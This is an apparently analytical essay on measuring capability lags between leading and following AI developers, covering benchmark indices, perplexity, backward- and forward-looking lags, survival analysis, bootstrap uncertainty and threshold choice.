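Suppose a coding test and a mathematics test each have 100 questions, all with a difficulty of 1,000 on CAISI's scale. Model A, from the leader, answers 80 coding and 50 mathematics questions correctly. Model B, which the follower releases five months later, answers 50 coding and 80 mathematics questions correctly.

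| | Coding | Mathematics | Average | Ability on CAISI's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 65% | 1,113 |
| Model B | 50% | 80% | 65% | 1,113 |

An equally weighted average gives both models 65. CAISI's formula also treats them as equal, because each got 130 of the 200 questions right. A 65% success rate means odds of 1.86, which puts both models 113 points above the difficulty of the questions. Epoch AI's formula would give them equal scores if the two tests had the same slope and noise. If the coding test had a steeper slope, it would count for more, and Model A would generally score higher.

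On any index that gives the two models equal scores, the follower has caught up after five months. On the coding test, it has not yet reached the leader's 80%. On the mathematics test, the follower reached 80% first, and the leader has not yet matched it.

### Whether one number can stand for ability

Both CAISI and Epoch AI assume that a single number can describe how good a model is, and that a model with a higher number should do better on every test. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test, which is meant to measure a broad ability that helps with many tasks.

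The main argument for this assumption is that results on different tests correlate strongly. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, which come from companies in different countries, have similar overall scores in CAISI's data and differ by at most seven points on each of the eight tests that both took.

Indices with quite different designs largely agree. When Kimi K3 came out, it had a score on the Artificial Analysis index but not on the ECI. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* used the past relation between the two indices to predict an ECI score of 158.3, with an 80% interval from 154.5 to 162.0. The model's score in Epoch AI's September data was 157.3. The ECI is also roughly consistent with METR's time horizons. Epoch AI noted that a gain of five ECI points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At 14 points a year,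 the frontier gains five points in a little over four months, not far from METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

Some of this agreement arises because almost every test score has risen since 2023, so nearly any two tests will correlate strongly when compared over several years. A lag usually depends on the much smaller differences between models released a few months apart, where the correlation is probably weaker. The Artificial Analysis index and the ECI generally agree well, but GLM-5.2's lag was twice as long on the ECI.

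CAISI's table also contains results that don't fit a single capability score. Claude Opus 4.6 is 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which should give it about three times the odds of answering each question correctly. But DeepSeek's model scored higher on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and much lower on the cyber test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The differences in mathematics are small and could be noise, but a model with three times the odds should have been clearly ahead. Epoch AI has also found signs of a second dimension in benchmark scores, on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out. It now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, and warns that a highly specialized model can get a low ECI score despite being very good in its own field.

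Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a different objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, whereas one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming. Without equal steps, nobody can say whether one improvement was larger than another. This is a serious problem for score gaps and for conversions from points to months, but much less of one for a lag measured from dates, which requires only that the scores rank models correctly. Stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another would change the score gaps, but the follower would still pass the leader's old score on the same day.

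If one number determined how well a model does on every test, all tests would give the same lag, apart from noise. For example, an ECI score of 150 corresponds to 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, so a developer would reach all three levels at the same time. When two tests give very different lags for the same pair of developers, and noise or missing results can't explain the gap, the developers must differ in more than overall ability. The lag on the index is then some average of the lags on individual tests, and it depends on which tests are included and how they are weighted.

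### The proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and requires no test questions (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. If the model always gives the right token a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as though it were guessing among four equally likely options.

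Pachocki wanted a shared measure for safety standards and published OpenAI's figures as a start. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, a week later, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become, with safeguards required before each step up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered perplexity a good candidate for one such measure in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

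Perplexity also has some advantages for measuring lags, because it changes smoothly and has no set of questions that models can finish answering correctly. But two developers' figures are comparable only if both use the same text and allow for the different ways their models divide it into tokens. For closed models, outsiders would also have to rely on figures from the developers, who rarely publish them.

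Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, giving the company's own loss figures and several objections. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training when models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

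Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much perplexity misses. Among open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity, ECI scores still rose over time, at 52% of the pace of the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for closed models. If it does, perplexity would exaggerate lags. A follower that needed 12 months to match the leader's perplexity would be only about six months behind on the ECI, because it would also benefit from a year's improvements in the later stages of training.

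## Lags that look back and lags that look forward

"China is eight months behind" can mean that the best Chinese models are as good as the best American models were eight months ago, which is a backward-looking lag. It can also mean that Chinese developers will need eight more months to reach today's American level, which is a forward-looking lag. Only the backward-looking lag can be measured now, because the forward-looking lag is a forecast until Chinese developers reach that level.

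*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that people who quote a gap in months usually mean the backward-looking lag. But someone who wants to know when a dangerous capability will be free to download needs the forward-looking lag.

### How the two lags differ

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured backward-looking lags on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A backward-looking lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops.

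The time-to-match lag at K3.1 Pro's score is 64 days and will not change. On December 3, the open-weight frontier's level was 93 days old. The headline of EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) mistakenly gives 93 days as the time Moonshot took to reach that level.

The earlier conversions from points to months divided the score gap by the leader's rate of progress, which gives a backward-looking lag. The forward-looking lag depends on the follower's rate instead, because the follower still has to cover those points at its own pace:

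forward-looking lag = score gap ÷ follower's rate

If the leader gains 14 points a year, a gap of eight points is a backward-looking lag of about seven months. A follower that gains only 10 points a year will need 9.6 months to cover them. A backward-looking lag is therefore an accurate forecast only if the follower moves as fast as the leader did.

### Open gaps and a false trend

To see whether followers are catching up, an analyst can plot many completed lags over time. Each completed lag has a start date, when the leader releases a model, and an end date, when the follower matches it. OpenAI released its first reasoning models on September 12, 2024, and by Raschka's count DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out on January 20, 2025. The analyst can plot this lag at either date, and the choice can create a trend that does not exist.

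Suppose a leader reaches the threshold on a new test every three months. (The tests have to be different, because on a single test a follower can't pass a high score before a lower one.) Every year, the follower takes 4, 12, 5 and 11 months to match the leader's four results. All the numbers are invented. On January 1, 2026, an analyst sees the following record, with brackets showing when the follower caught up:

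| Leader reaches the threshold in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 months (May 2023) | 4 months (May 2024) | 4 months (May 2025) |
| April | 12 months (April 2024) | 12 months (April 2025) | open, 9 months so far |
| July | 5 months (December 2023) | 5 months (December 2024) | 5 months (December 2025) |
| October | 11 months (September 2024) | 11 months (September 2025) | open, 3 months so far |
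| **Average of completed lags** | **8 months** | **8 months** | **4.5 months** |

The average seems to have almost halved in 2025, although the follower is as slow as before. A gap that opened in April 2025 appears in the completed data only if the follower closed it within nine months, and one that opened in October only if it closed within three. The average leaves out the long gaps of 2025 because they are still open. Once the follower has closed them, the 2025 average will return to eight months, but by then the entries for 2026 will look too short.

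Treating the open gaps as though they had ended on January 1 still makes the average far too low. With lags of 4, 9, 5 and 3 months, the average for 2025 would be 5.3 months.

The same thing happens in real data. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to reach 155, 156 and 157 on the ECI. American models had reached those levels in December, February and March, so the lags were 7.1, 5.3 and 4.4 months. Because one Chinese release closed all three gaps on the same day, the gaps that opened later had to be shorter. This makes China seem to catch up quickly over the winter on a chart that dates each lag by the American release. The gap at 158 also opened in March, and no Chinese model had closed it by September 1, almost six months later.

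### Dating lags by the follower's release

The usual fix is to date each lag by the day the follower caught up. In the invented series, the follower closed gaps of 12, 11, 4 and 5 months in 2024, and four gaps of the same lengths in 2025. The average is eight months in both years, as it should be. Raschka's lags at release work this way, as does any method that starts from a follower's model and looks back for the leader's first model that equaled it.

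This moves the problem from the end of the record, where the missing data don't exist yet, to the beginning, where an analyst can fix it by collecting older data. For example, the table shows the follower closing only two gaps in 2023, of four and five months, because it leaves out gaps that opened in 2022.

Dating lags by the follower's release also delays evidence that the follower is falling further behind. If the follower in the example stopped releasing models, the chart would end at eight months. The growing delay would show up only when the follower released a model that closed some of the old gaps. It therefore helps to report the ages of the open gaps alongside the completed lags.

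### Treating unfinished waits as data

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a study ends while some patients are still alive. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, uses these unfinished waits, which statisticians call censored observations, instead of dropping them. If a gap has been open for nine months, its final length is unknown, but it is at least nine months.

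The standard Kaplan–Meier method estimates S(m), the share of gaps that last longer than m months. At each age at which some gap closed, the analyst counts the gaps that were still open and under observation just before that age (n) and those that closed at it (d). The estimate multiplies the shares that stayed open:

S(m) = product of (1 − d ÷ n) over all closing ages up to m

The four gaps of 2025 show how this works. The October gap is only three months old, so it provides no information about month four and drops out of the count. At four months, one of the remaining three gaps closes, so two thirds stay open. At five months, one of the remaining two closes, which halves the share still open to one third. The last gap is still open at nine months, so an estimated one third of gaps last longer than nine months.

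Half of the gaps actually close within five months, so that estimate is much closer to the truth than the completed lags alone, which suggest that all of them do. Four observations aren't enough to calculate the average, because nobody knows yet how long the remaining third will last. With all 12 gaps in the table, the method gives an average of 7.7 months, close to the true average of eight.

Two of the method's assumptions are doubtful for gaps between AI developers. The first is that gaps close independently. One release often closes many at once, as Kimi K3 did, so 50 thresholds may contain only as much information as five or ten releases, and a standard formula would understate the uncertainty. The second is that the gaps still open will close at the same rate as earlier gaps of the same age, which is probably false if the leader has just made an unusually large jump.

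### When the leader jumps

If the leader suddenly gains five extra points, the backward-looking lag does not change at first, because the leader still passed the follower's current score on the same date. The forward-looking lag grows immediately, by about four months if the follower gains 14 points a year.

In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on tests of hacking skills. They had matched closed models released between November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI warned that its result was "not predictive of whether future open weight models will replicate" those jumps.

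AISI still concluded that defenders have a short window before today's capabilities may become available without the same safeguards. That is sensible advice, since it is safer to prepare too early than too late. But the length of the window is a forward-looking lag, so adding four to seven months to April 2026 would not reliably predict when it ends.

### Forecasts for the level of Mythos Preview

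*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, written just after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, tries to forecast the forward-looking lag directly by estimating when Chinese models will match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on April 7. Mythos Preview had no ECI score, so the essay derived a score of 161 from results on Anthropic's own version of the index. It then fitted straight lines to the scores of Chinese models and extended them to 161.

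| Line extended | Reaches 161 on | Months after April 7 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | March 7, 2027 | 11.0 | December 28 to June 18 (8.7 to 14.4 months) |
| Moonshot | December 23, 2026 | 8.6 | November 7 to February 22 (7.1 to 10.6 months) |
| Z.ai | December 31, 2026 | 8.8 | October 24 to April 21 (6.6 to 12.5 months) |

All three forecasts are longer than Chinese models' average lag of seven months, though well within the past range of four to 14 months. They are also longer than the essay's backward-looking lag of about five months for Kimi K3. One reason is that the essay's target was above the American trend. Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier was at about 159.5 in the week Mythos Preview came out.

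Z.ai's chief executive gave a similar date, telling Elon Musk in June that Z.ai's models would be in the "Mythos class" before the first quarter of 2027, according to *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026). Companies have reasons to be optimistic about their own products, but this prediction was consistent with the trend line.

The forecasts for single companies don't fit well with the forecast for China as a whole. If Moonshot reaches 161 in December, the Chinese frontier also reaches it then, not in March as the national forecast implies. The forecasts differ because they extend much the same data in different ways. Those for the fastest companies are probably somewhat too early, because picking the companies that have recently improved most also picks those that have recently been lucky. The national forecast may be too late if it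 misses a real acceleration at one company.

The intervals are also too narrow. The one for the Chinese frontier is calculated as if Mythos Preview's score were exactly 161, although the essay's own 90% interval for that score runs from 158 to 166. At Moonshot's fitted pace of 13.8 points a year, a true score of 166 would make the date more than four months later, and a true score of 158 would make it almost three months earlier.

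### Whether a follower has reached it

No Chinese model had scored 161 by September 1, 2026, when Kimi K3 was China's best at 157.3. The obvious candidate to have reached 161 since then is K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced on October 23. Epoch AI does not seem to have published an ECI score for it, so we have to rely on other indices to judge whether it has.

That evidence suggests that K3.1 Pro reached that level. It scored higher on the Progress Index than any closed model publicly available before September, including Claude Fable 5, which the essay describes as probably a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview and only slightly weaker. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro also passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. GPT-6 Astra has an ECI score of 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra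 leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

If K3.1 Pro did match Mythos Preview, the lag was 6.5 months to the day Moonshot unveiled K3.1 Pro, or 6.9 months to the release of its weights. Both figures are shorter than all three central forecasts and just below the lower end of Moonshot's interval.

But there are two reasons for doubt. Chinese models can look better on Artificial Analysis' indices than on the ECI, where GLM-5.2's lag was twice as long. The target has also moved, because Epoch AI recalculates its scores. Fable 5's score was 160 when the essay appeared and 162.5 in the September data. If Mythos Preview's estimated score rose by the same amount, the target is now 163.5.

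This shifts the date by about two months. Starting from Kimi K3's 157.3 and gaining 13.8 points a year, Moonshot would reach 161 around October 22, the day before it unveiled K3.1 Pro, and 163.5 in late December, almost exactly when the essay predicted. K3.1 Pro is therefore probably close to the level of Mythos Preview, but without an ECI score nobody can tell whether it is above or below. If it fell short and no other Chinese model has reached that level, Mythos Preview had gone unmatched for almost eight months by December 5, and the central forecasts could still turn out to be right.

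Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The model may therefore match Mythos Preview on a general index and still be well behind it at hacking, so a match on the index would not resolve AISI's concern.

The American frontier has also moved far beyond 161. *The Epoch Brief* reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A Chinese developer that stood at 161 in November and gained 14 points a year would need 11 months to reach 174.

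## Choosing the score to match and deciding what counts as equal

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. DeepSeek took either 4.3 or 8.5 months to match it, depending on which score is used. On the ECI, DeepSeek's R1 scored above o1-preview when it came out on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) uses its own composite of tests from that period. On that composite, R1 was 12.1 points short, and DeepSeek matched o1-preview only with the May 2025 version of R1, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release.

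The 8.5 months may combine the release date of one model with the score of another. Cloutier and colleagues count from the release of o1-preview but then refer to "o1". The full o1 came out in December 2024 and was much stronger. In the data from Epoch AI's May 2026 study of open-weight models, o1-preview scores 136.0 on the ECI, R1 139.9, the May version of R1 142.2 and the full o1 142.8. Cloutier and colleagues' composite puts R1 clearly behind and its May version level, which looks more like a comparison with the full o1. If so, the lag should be counted from December and is 5.3 months.

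### How the threshold changes the lag

The threshold matters just as much within a single index. These lags all come from the same ECI data and cover less than a year:

| Threshold | First closed model to reach it | First open-weight model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135.97 (o1-preview's score) | o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | R1, January 20, 2025 | 4.3 months |
| 139 | o1, December 17, 2024 | R1, January 20, 2025 | 1.1 months |
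| 140 | o1, December 17, 2024 | R1 (May version), May 28, 2025 | 5.3 months |
| 142.83 (o1's score) | o1, December 17, 2024 | Qwen3 (July version), July 25, 2025 | 7.2 months |

Raising the threshold from 139 to 140 makes the lag almost five times as long, because R1 scored 139.86 and so meets only the lower threshold. The 90% interval for that score runs from 137.4 to 145.2, so R1's true score could be on either side of 140.

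The table also shows how jumps in score generally affect the lag. When a leader's new model jumps over a range of scores, the leader reaches them all on the same day, but the follower usually reaches the higher ones later than the lower ones, so matching the leader's own score gives the longest lag in that range. When a follower's new model jumps over a range, the follower reaches all the scores on the same day, but the leader had passed the lower ones earlier than the higher ones, so matching the follower's own score gives the shortest lag.

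Studies that measure how long it took to match a famous model therefore tend to find longer lags than studies that, like yaroslavvb's, start from a follower's release and look back. For example, R1 took 4.3 months to match o1-preview, but a closed model had first reached R1's own score only 1.1 months before R1 came out.

An analyst who has already seen the data can pick the threshold that gives the most convenient lag, so it is better to fix the thresholds in advance or report the lag at many of them. If a particular score matters in practice, such as the level at which a model becomes useful to attackers, it makes sense to use that score even if its lag is unusual.

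### Epoch AI's rule for open-weight models

After choosing a threshold score, the analyst needs a rule for deciding whether a follower that scores slightly lower has matched it. Epoch AI's May 2026 study, by Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards, counts the follower as having matched the leader unless the leader is significantly better.

The study covers every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, Emberson and Edwards take the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far. They look back through the models that had held the overall record and find the last day on which the record holder was not significantly better than this open model. The lag is the time since that day, which is in effect the time since a closed developer first released a model significantly better than the open one. The average lag over all the days is four months.

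Under Epoch AI's strict rule, which requires the open model to have the higher estimated score, the average is six months.

The last day of the study shows where the extra two months come from. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6. The table shows its lag on May 28, depending on how far up the list of record holders one counts it as level:

| Highest record holder that counts as matched | Its score compared with Kimi K2.6 | First better model that remains unmatched | Lag on May 28 |
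|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 1.4 points lower | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 6.3 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9 points higher | GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | 5.5 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.6 points higher | Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 4.3 points higher | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 19, 2026 | 3.2 months |

Under the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was 6.3 months behind. If the data cannot separate it from models that scored 2.6 points higher, it was 3.7 months behind.

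### How the bootstrap works

Epoch AI used the bootstrap to decide whether one model is significantly better than another. The bootstrap measures how much an estimate depends on the particular data behind it. Epoch AI started with a long list of benchmark results, each of which was one model's score on one test. It drew a new list of the same length at random from the original, putting each result back before drawing the next. Some results therefore appeared two or three times in the new list, and about 37% did not appear. Epoch AI then recalculated the whole index from the new list, and repeated the process many times.

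If a model's high ECI score depends on one lucky result, the score will fall whenever the new list leaves that result out, but it will barely change if the model did well on many tests. The spread of a model's scores across the repetitions shows how uncertain its original score is.

Emberson and Edwards count an open model as level with an earlier record holder if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the repetitions. With 1,000 repetitions, an open model that beats the closed one in 60 counts as level, although it lost the other 940. If it wins only 40, the closed model is significantly better.

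They compare the two models' scores within each repetition, which statisticians call pairing. This removes a lot of irrelevant uncertainty. For example, Epoch AI sets GPT-5's score at 150, yet the score's 90% interval in the May data runs from 146.4 to 157.6. Much of that range presumably comes from the whole scale shifting between repetitions, which moves both models in the same direction and so has little effect on which is ahead.

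In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index from the bootstrap to a Bayesian model, which finds a range of plausible values for each model's capability and each test's difficulty. According to Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026), the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Epoch AI explains that GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which fix the scale, now have no uncertainty, and that every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. An analyst could still apply the 5% rule by counting how often the open model is ahead among the plausible values.

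### Why uncertainty favours the follower

Under the 5% rule, a gap counts only if the closed model is clearly better, so noisier data shortens the follower's measured lag.

If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the follower counts as level when:

score gap < 1.645 × s

Here s is the standard error of the score gap, which measures how far the gap would typically move if one repeated the exercise with different test results. If s is one point, a follower can be 1.6 points behind and still count as level. If s is two points, it can be 3.3 points behind. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, the leader gains 1.6 points in about six weeks and 3.3 points in almost three months. Doubling s from one point to two would therefore shorten the measured lag by roughly another six weeks, even if neither side's models changed.

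For the same reason, better testing can lengthen the measured lag. Bogaart and colleagues reported that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly between October 2025, when Epoch AI put it at three months, and May 2026. If s had fallen by 0.7 points between the two studies, that alone would have added about a month. The gap may well have widened, and the two averages also cover different periods.

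When two models are equally good, the 5% rule counts the follower as level about 95% of the time, and the strict rule does so about half the time. The 5% rule therefore gives roughly the earliest date the follower might have caught up, while the strict rule gives the date by which it probably had. A third option is to require the follower to be significantly better than the leader's old model, which by a rough symmetry would put the average lag at about eight months.

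Six months therefore seems a better central estimate than four for the lag of open-weight models in early 2026. The score gap also supports this, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for the average gap is 7 to 11 points, or six to just over nine months at 14 points a year. Someone preparing for the misuse of open models might still plan for a four-month lag, to be safe.

### A tolerance of one point

Epoch AI's comparison of China and the United States, which produced the seven-month average and the range of four to 14 months, uses a simpler rule. It counts two models as equal if their ECI scores are within one point of each other.

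The study keeps only the models that set a record for their country when they came out. It also drops each country's first model, Meta's LLaMA-65B and the Chinese Baichuan1-7B, because the data start in January 2023 and neither model was likely at the true frontier. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and measures how long ago the best American model last scored the same or lower.

A fixed tolerance is easy to understand and does not grow when the data get noisier. But one point represents 26 days of progress at the recent pace and two months at the pace of 2023. The size of a point also depends on the scale, and Epoch AI says it may revisit the two models that fix the scale. If it put GPT-5 at 170 instead of 150 and left Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, all score gaps would double, and a one-point tolerance would cover half as much difference in ability.

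Some comparisons set no explicit tolerance. Cloutier and colleagues count DeepSeek's V3 as having matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a composite score of 94.1 against 95.5. That seems reasonable, but a strict rule requiring an equal or higher score would not have counted it as a match.

### When revised scores change a past match

Because ECI scores shift between editions of the data, a model can match another in one edition and not in the next. This happened with DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out on December 1, 2025, and OpenAI's o3, which had come out on April 16:

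| | Data in the US–China study | Data in the May 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.60 | 146.46 |
| o3 | 146.76 | 147.27 |
| Score gap | 2.16 | 0.81 |
| Equal within one point | no | yes |

In the US–China study, Epoch AI noted that no Chinese model had yet passed o3. With the later scores and the same one-point tolerance, DeepSeek's V3.2 had matched o3 on December 1, after 7.5 months. The models had not changed, but V3.2's score had risen by 1.9 points and o3's by 0.5, both well within the scores' uncertainty.

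The revision has a larger effect on China's overall lag, cutting it almost in half for the same day, December 1, 2025. With the earlier scores, o3 was the first American model more than a point ahead of China's best, so China was 7.5 months behind. With the later scores, V3.2 is within a point of both o3 and Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July, though the gap to Grok 4 is only 0.03 below the one-point cutoff. The first American model more than a point ahead is then GPT-5, released on August 7, so China was 3.8 months behind.

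A strict rule would have given 7.5 months with both sets of scores, because V3.2 is below o3 in both. But revisions can also change the result under a strict rule. In the US–China data, DeepSeek's original V3 from December 2024 and its March 2025 update share a score of 136.5, which is above o1-preview's 135.3. If that score is dated by the December release, DeepSeek matched o1-preview in 3.5 months. The May 2026 data give the two versions separate scores, 133.1 for the original and 137.2 for the update. The original now falls short of o1-preview, so R1 becomes the first DeepSeek model to match it, and the lag becomes 4.3 months.

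A published lag should therefore include the date of the data used to calculate it. Calculating the lag from two editions of the index is also an easy way to check whether the result depends on a difference of a few tenths of a point.

### How noisy a single test is

Scores on a single test are usually noisier than scores on an index. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is approximately:

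standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

On a test with 200 questions, a model that scores 70% has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The standard error would be 3.5 points at a score of 50% and 2.1 points at 90%. The difference between two models that both score around 70% has a larger standard error, about 4.6 points, because both scores contain error. If the leader gains two points a month on this test, 4.6 points is more than two months of progress.

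Running the test again does little to reduce the error. After 16 runs on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI reports one model's average as 55%, plus or minus three points. The formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points for a single run, so the 15 further runs barely reduced it. Repeated runs average out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck of which questions are on the test, which evidently accounts for most of the error here.

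An analyst who cares only about the exact questions on the test can ignore the luck of which questions were chosen. But analysts normally use a lag on GPQA Diamond as evidence about scientific knowledge in general, and then this luck matters.

Comparing the models question by question reduces the error, for much the same reason that pairing helps with the bootstrap. Suppose the leader's model answers 144 of 200 questions correctly (72%) and the follower's answers 136 (68%). They both get 120 right and 40 wrong. The leader's model alone gets 24 right, and the follower's alone gets 16 right. Only these 40 questions can separate the two models, and the standard error of the difference is:

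√(24 + 16 − 8² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 3.1 percentage points

Here 8 is the difference in the number of correct answers. The standard error is a third smaller than the 4.6 points that treating the scores as unrelated would give. The measured gap of four points is still only 1.3 standard errors, so the follower would count as level under a 5% rule but behind under a strict one.

### The winner's curse

Noise makes the dates uncertain and also tends to make them too early, because the first model to cross a threshold is often one whose score benefited from luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

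Suppose the threshold is 70% on a test with 200 questions, and a developer's models would each score 66% on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Each model then has about a 13% chance of reaching the threshold by luck, with at least 140 correct answers. If the developer has five such models, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will. Because a frontier never falls, a single lucky score permanently sets the date when the developer is counted as reaching the threshold.

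If both sides have the same number of models on the test, both dates will be too early by a similar amount, and the lag will be about right. If one side has more models, its date will be too early by a larger amount. On this test, the best score among five equally good models is on average 3.9 points too high, compared with 1.9 points for the best of two. If scores rise by two points a month, the side with five models reaches a threshold about a month too early relative to the side with two.

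Organisations that run benchmarks often test more closed models than open ones. This makes the leader's dates earlier, so open models look further behind than they are. Testing many of the follower's models and only a few of the leader's would make the lag look too short.

Testing the same model in several settings has a similar effect. Epoch AI's May data list GPT-5.2 with five levels of reasoning effort. If an analyst uses the best result on each test, a model with several settings has more chances to score high by luck. The lower settings add little to this effect because they usually score worse.

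These calculations exaggerate the problem somewhat because they treat each model's luck as independent. All the models answer the same questions, and questions that happen to be easy for one model are probably easy for similar models too. This shared luck raises both developers' scores, so it has less effect on the lag.

Giving new questions to the first model that crossed the threshold would remove most of the remaining bias, as long as the analyst uses the new score alone instead of averaging it with the original lucky one. Most benchmarks have no spare questions, so a more practical check is to recalculate the lag without that model. If the crossing date moves by months, and the next model to cross is only slightly different, the original date may be largely due to luck.

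## Few releases and missing results

Outsiders see a developer's progress only when it releases a model, although the developer may have reached that level earlier in private. A developer's best measured score stays flat between releases, and a follower's new model rarely scores exactly the same as one of the leader's. Analysts therefore have to decide when the leader passed the follower's level and how to handle models that nobody tested.

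### Starting the clock between two releases

Just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for the model from the first test results. In the essay's data, this score put Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (released February 5) and GPT-5.4 Pro (released March 5).

The essay calculates the lag from both dates. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first American model above Kimi K3's level. Counting from its release gives the time-to-match lag as defined earlier, which is 133 days, or 4.37 months. This may be too short, because OpenAI could have had a model at Kimi K3's level before March 5 without releasing it. Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, the nearest model below that level, gives 161 days, or 5.29 months. This is probably too long, because GPT-5.3 Codex was not quite as good as Kimi K3.

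If the leader improved steadily between the two releases, an analyst can estimate the date in between:

start date = d₁ + (s − s₁) ÷ (s₂ − s₁) × (d₂ − d₁)

Here s is the follower's score, and s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the leader's models just below and just above it, released on dates d₁ and d₂. This formula gives 5.27 months in the essay, almost the same as the upper figure, because Kimi K3 scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.3 Codex. If Kimi K3 had scored halfway between the two models, the result would have been 4.83 months.

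The range from 4.37 to 5.29 months is calculated as if all the scores were exact, so it is not a margin of error. The essay's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. Compared with the American scores in Epoch AI's May data, the lag would be 7.1 months if the true score were at the bottom of that interval and 2.8 months if it were at the top.

A small revision can move the whole range. In the May data, GPT-5.3 Codex scores 155.9, which is 0.4 points above Kimi K3's preliminary score. With that score, the range would be 5.3 to 7.1 months, because OpenAI would have passed Kimi K3's level on February 5, and the previous American record was GPT-5.2 Pro's 154.2 from December. Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 at 157.3, which brings the lower figure back to 4.4 months.

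The end date also depends on what is being compared. According to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3*, people could use the model on Moonshot's own service from July 16, but the weights were to follow by July 27. July 16 is the right date for comparing China with the United States. For open against closed models, the end date should be when the weights are released, and a release on July 27 would make the range 4.7 to 5.7 months.

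### Fitting a line to each side

An analyst can fit a line to each side's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines, instead of relying on the nearest releases. This converts points to months as before, but it uses the vertical gap between the lines instead of the gap between the latest scores, and divides it by the slope of the leader's line. The essay calculates a gap of 6.08 months at Kimi K3's release.

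The essay favors lines because they treat both developers alike, reflect the longer trend and show whether the lag is changing. For example, if the leader's line rises by 14 points a year and the follower's by 12, the lag grows by about 1.7 months a year.

But a straight line can hide a real change of pace. Suppose a leader gains six points a year for 18 months and then 14 points a year for another 18, and the follower repeats the same path six months later. A line fitted to the leader's daily scores over the three years rises by 10 points a year, and the follower's line rises by 8.1. On the last day the lines are 7.6 points apart, which gives a lag of nine months instead of the true six. The follower also appears to be falling further behind, even though its lag is constant.

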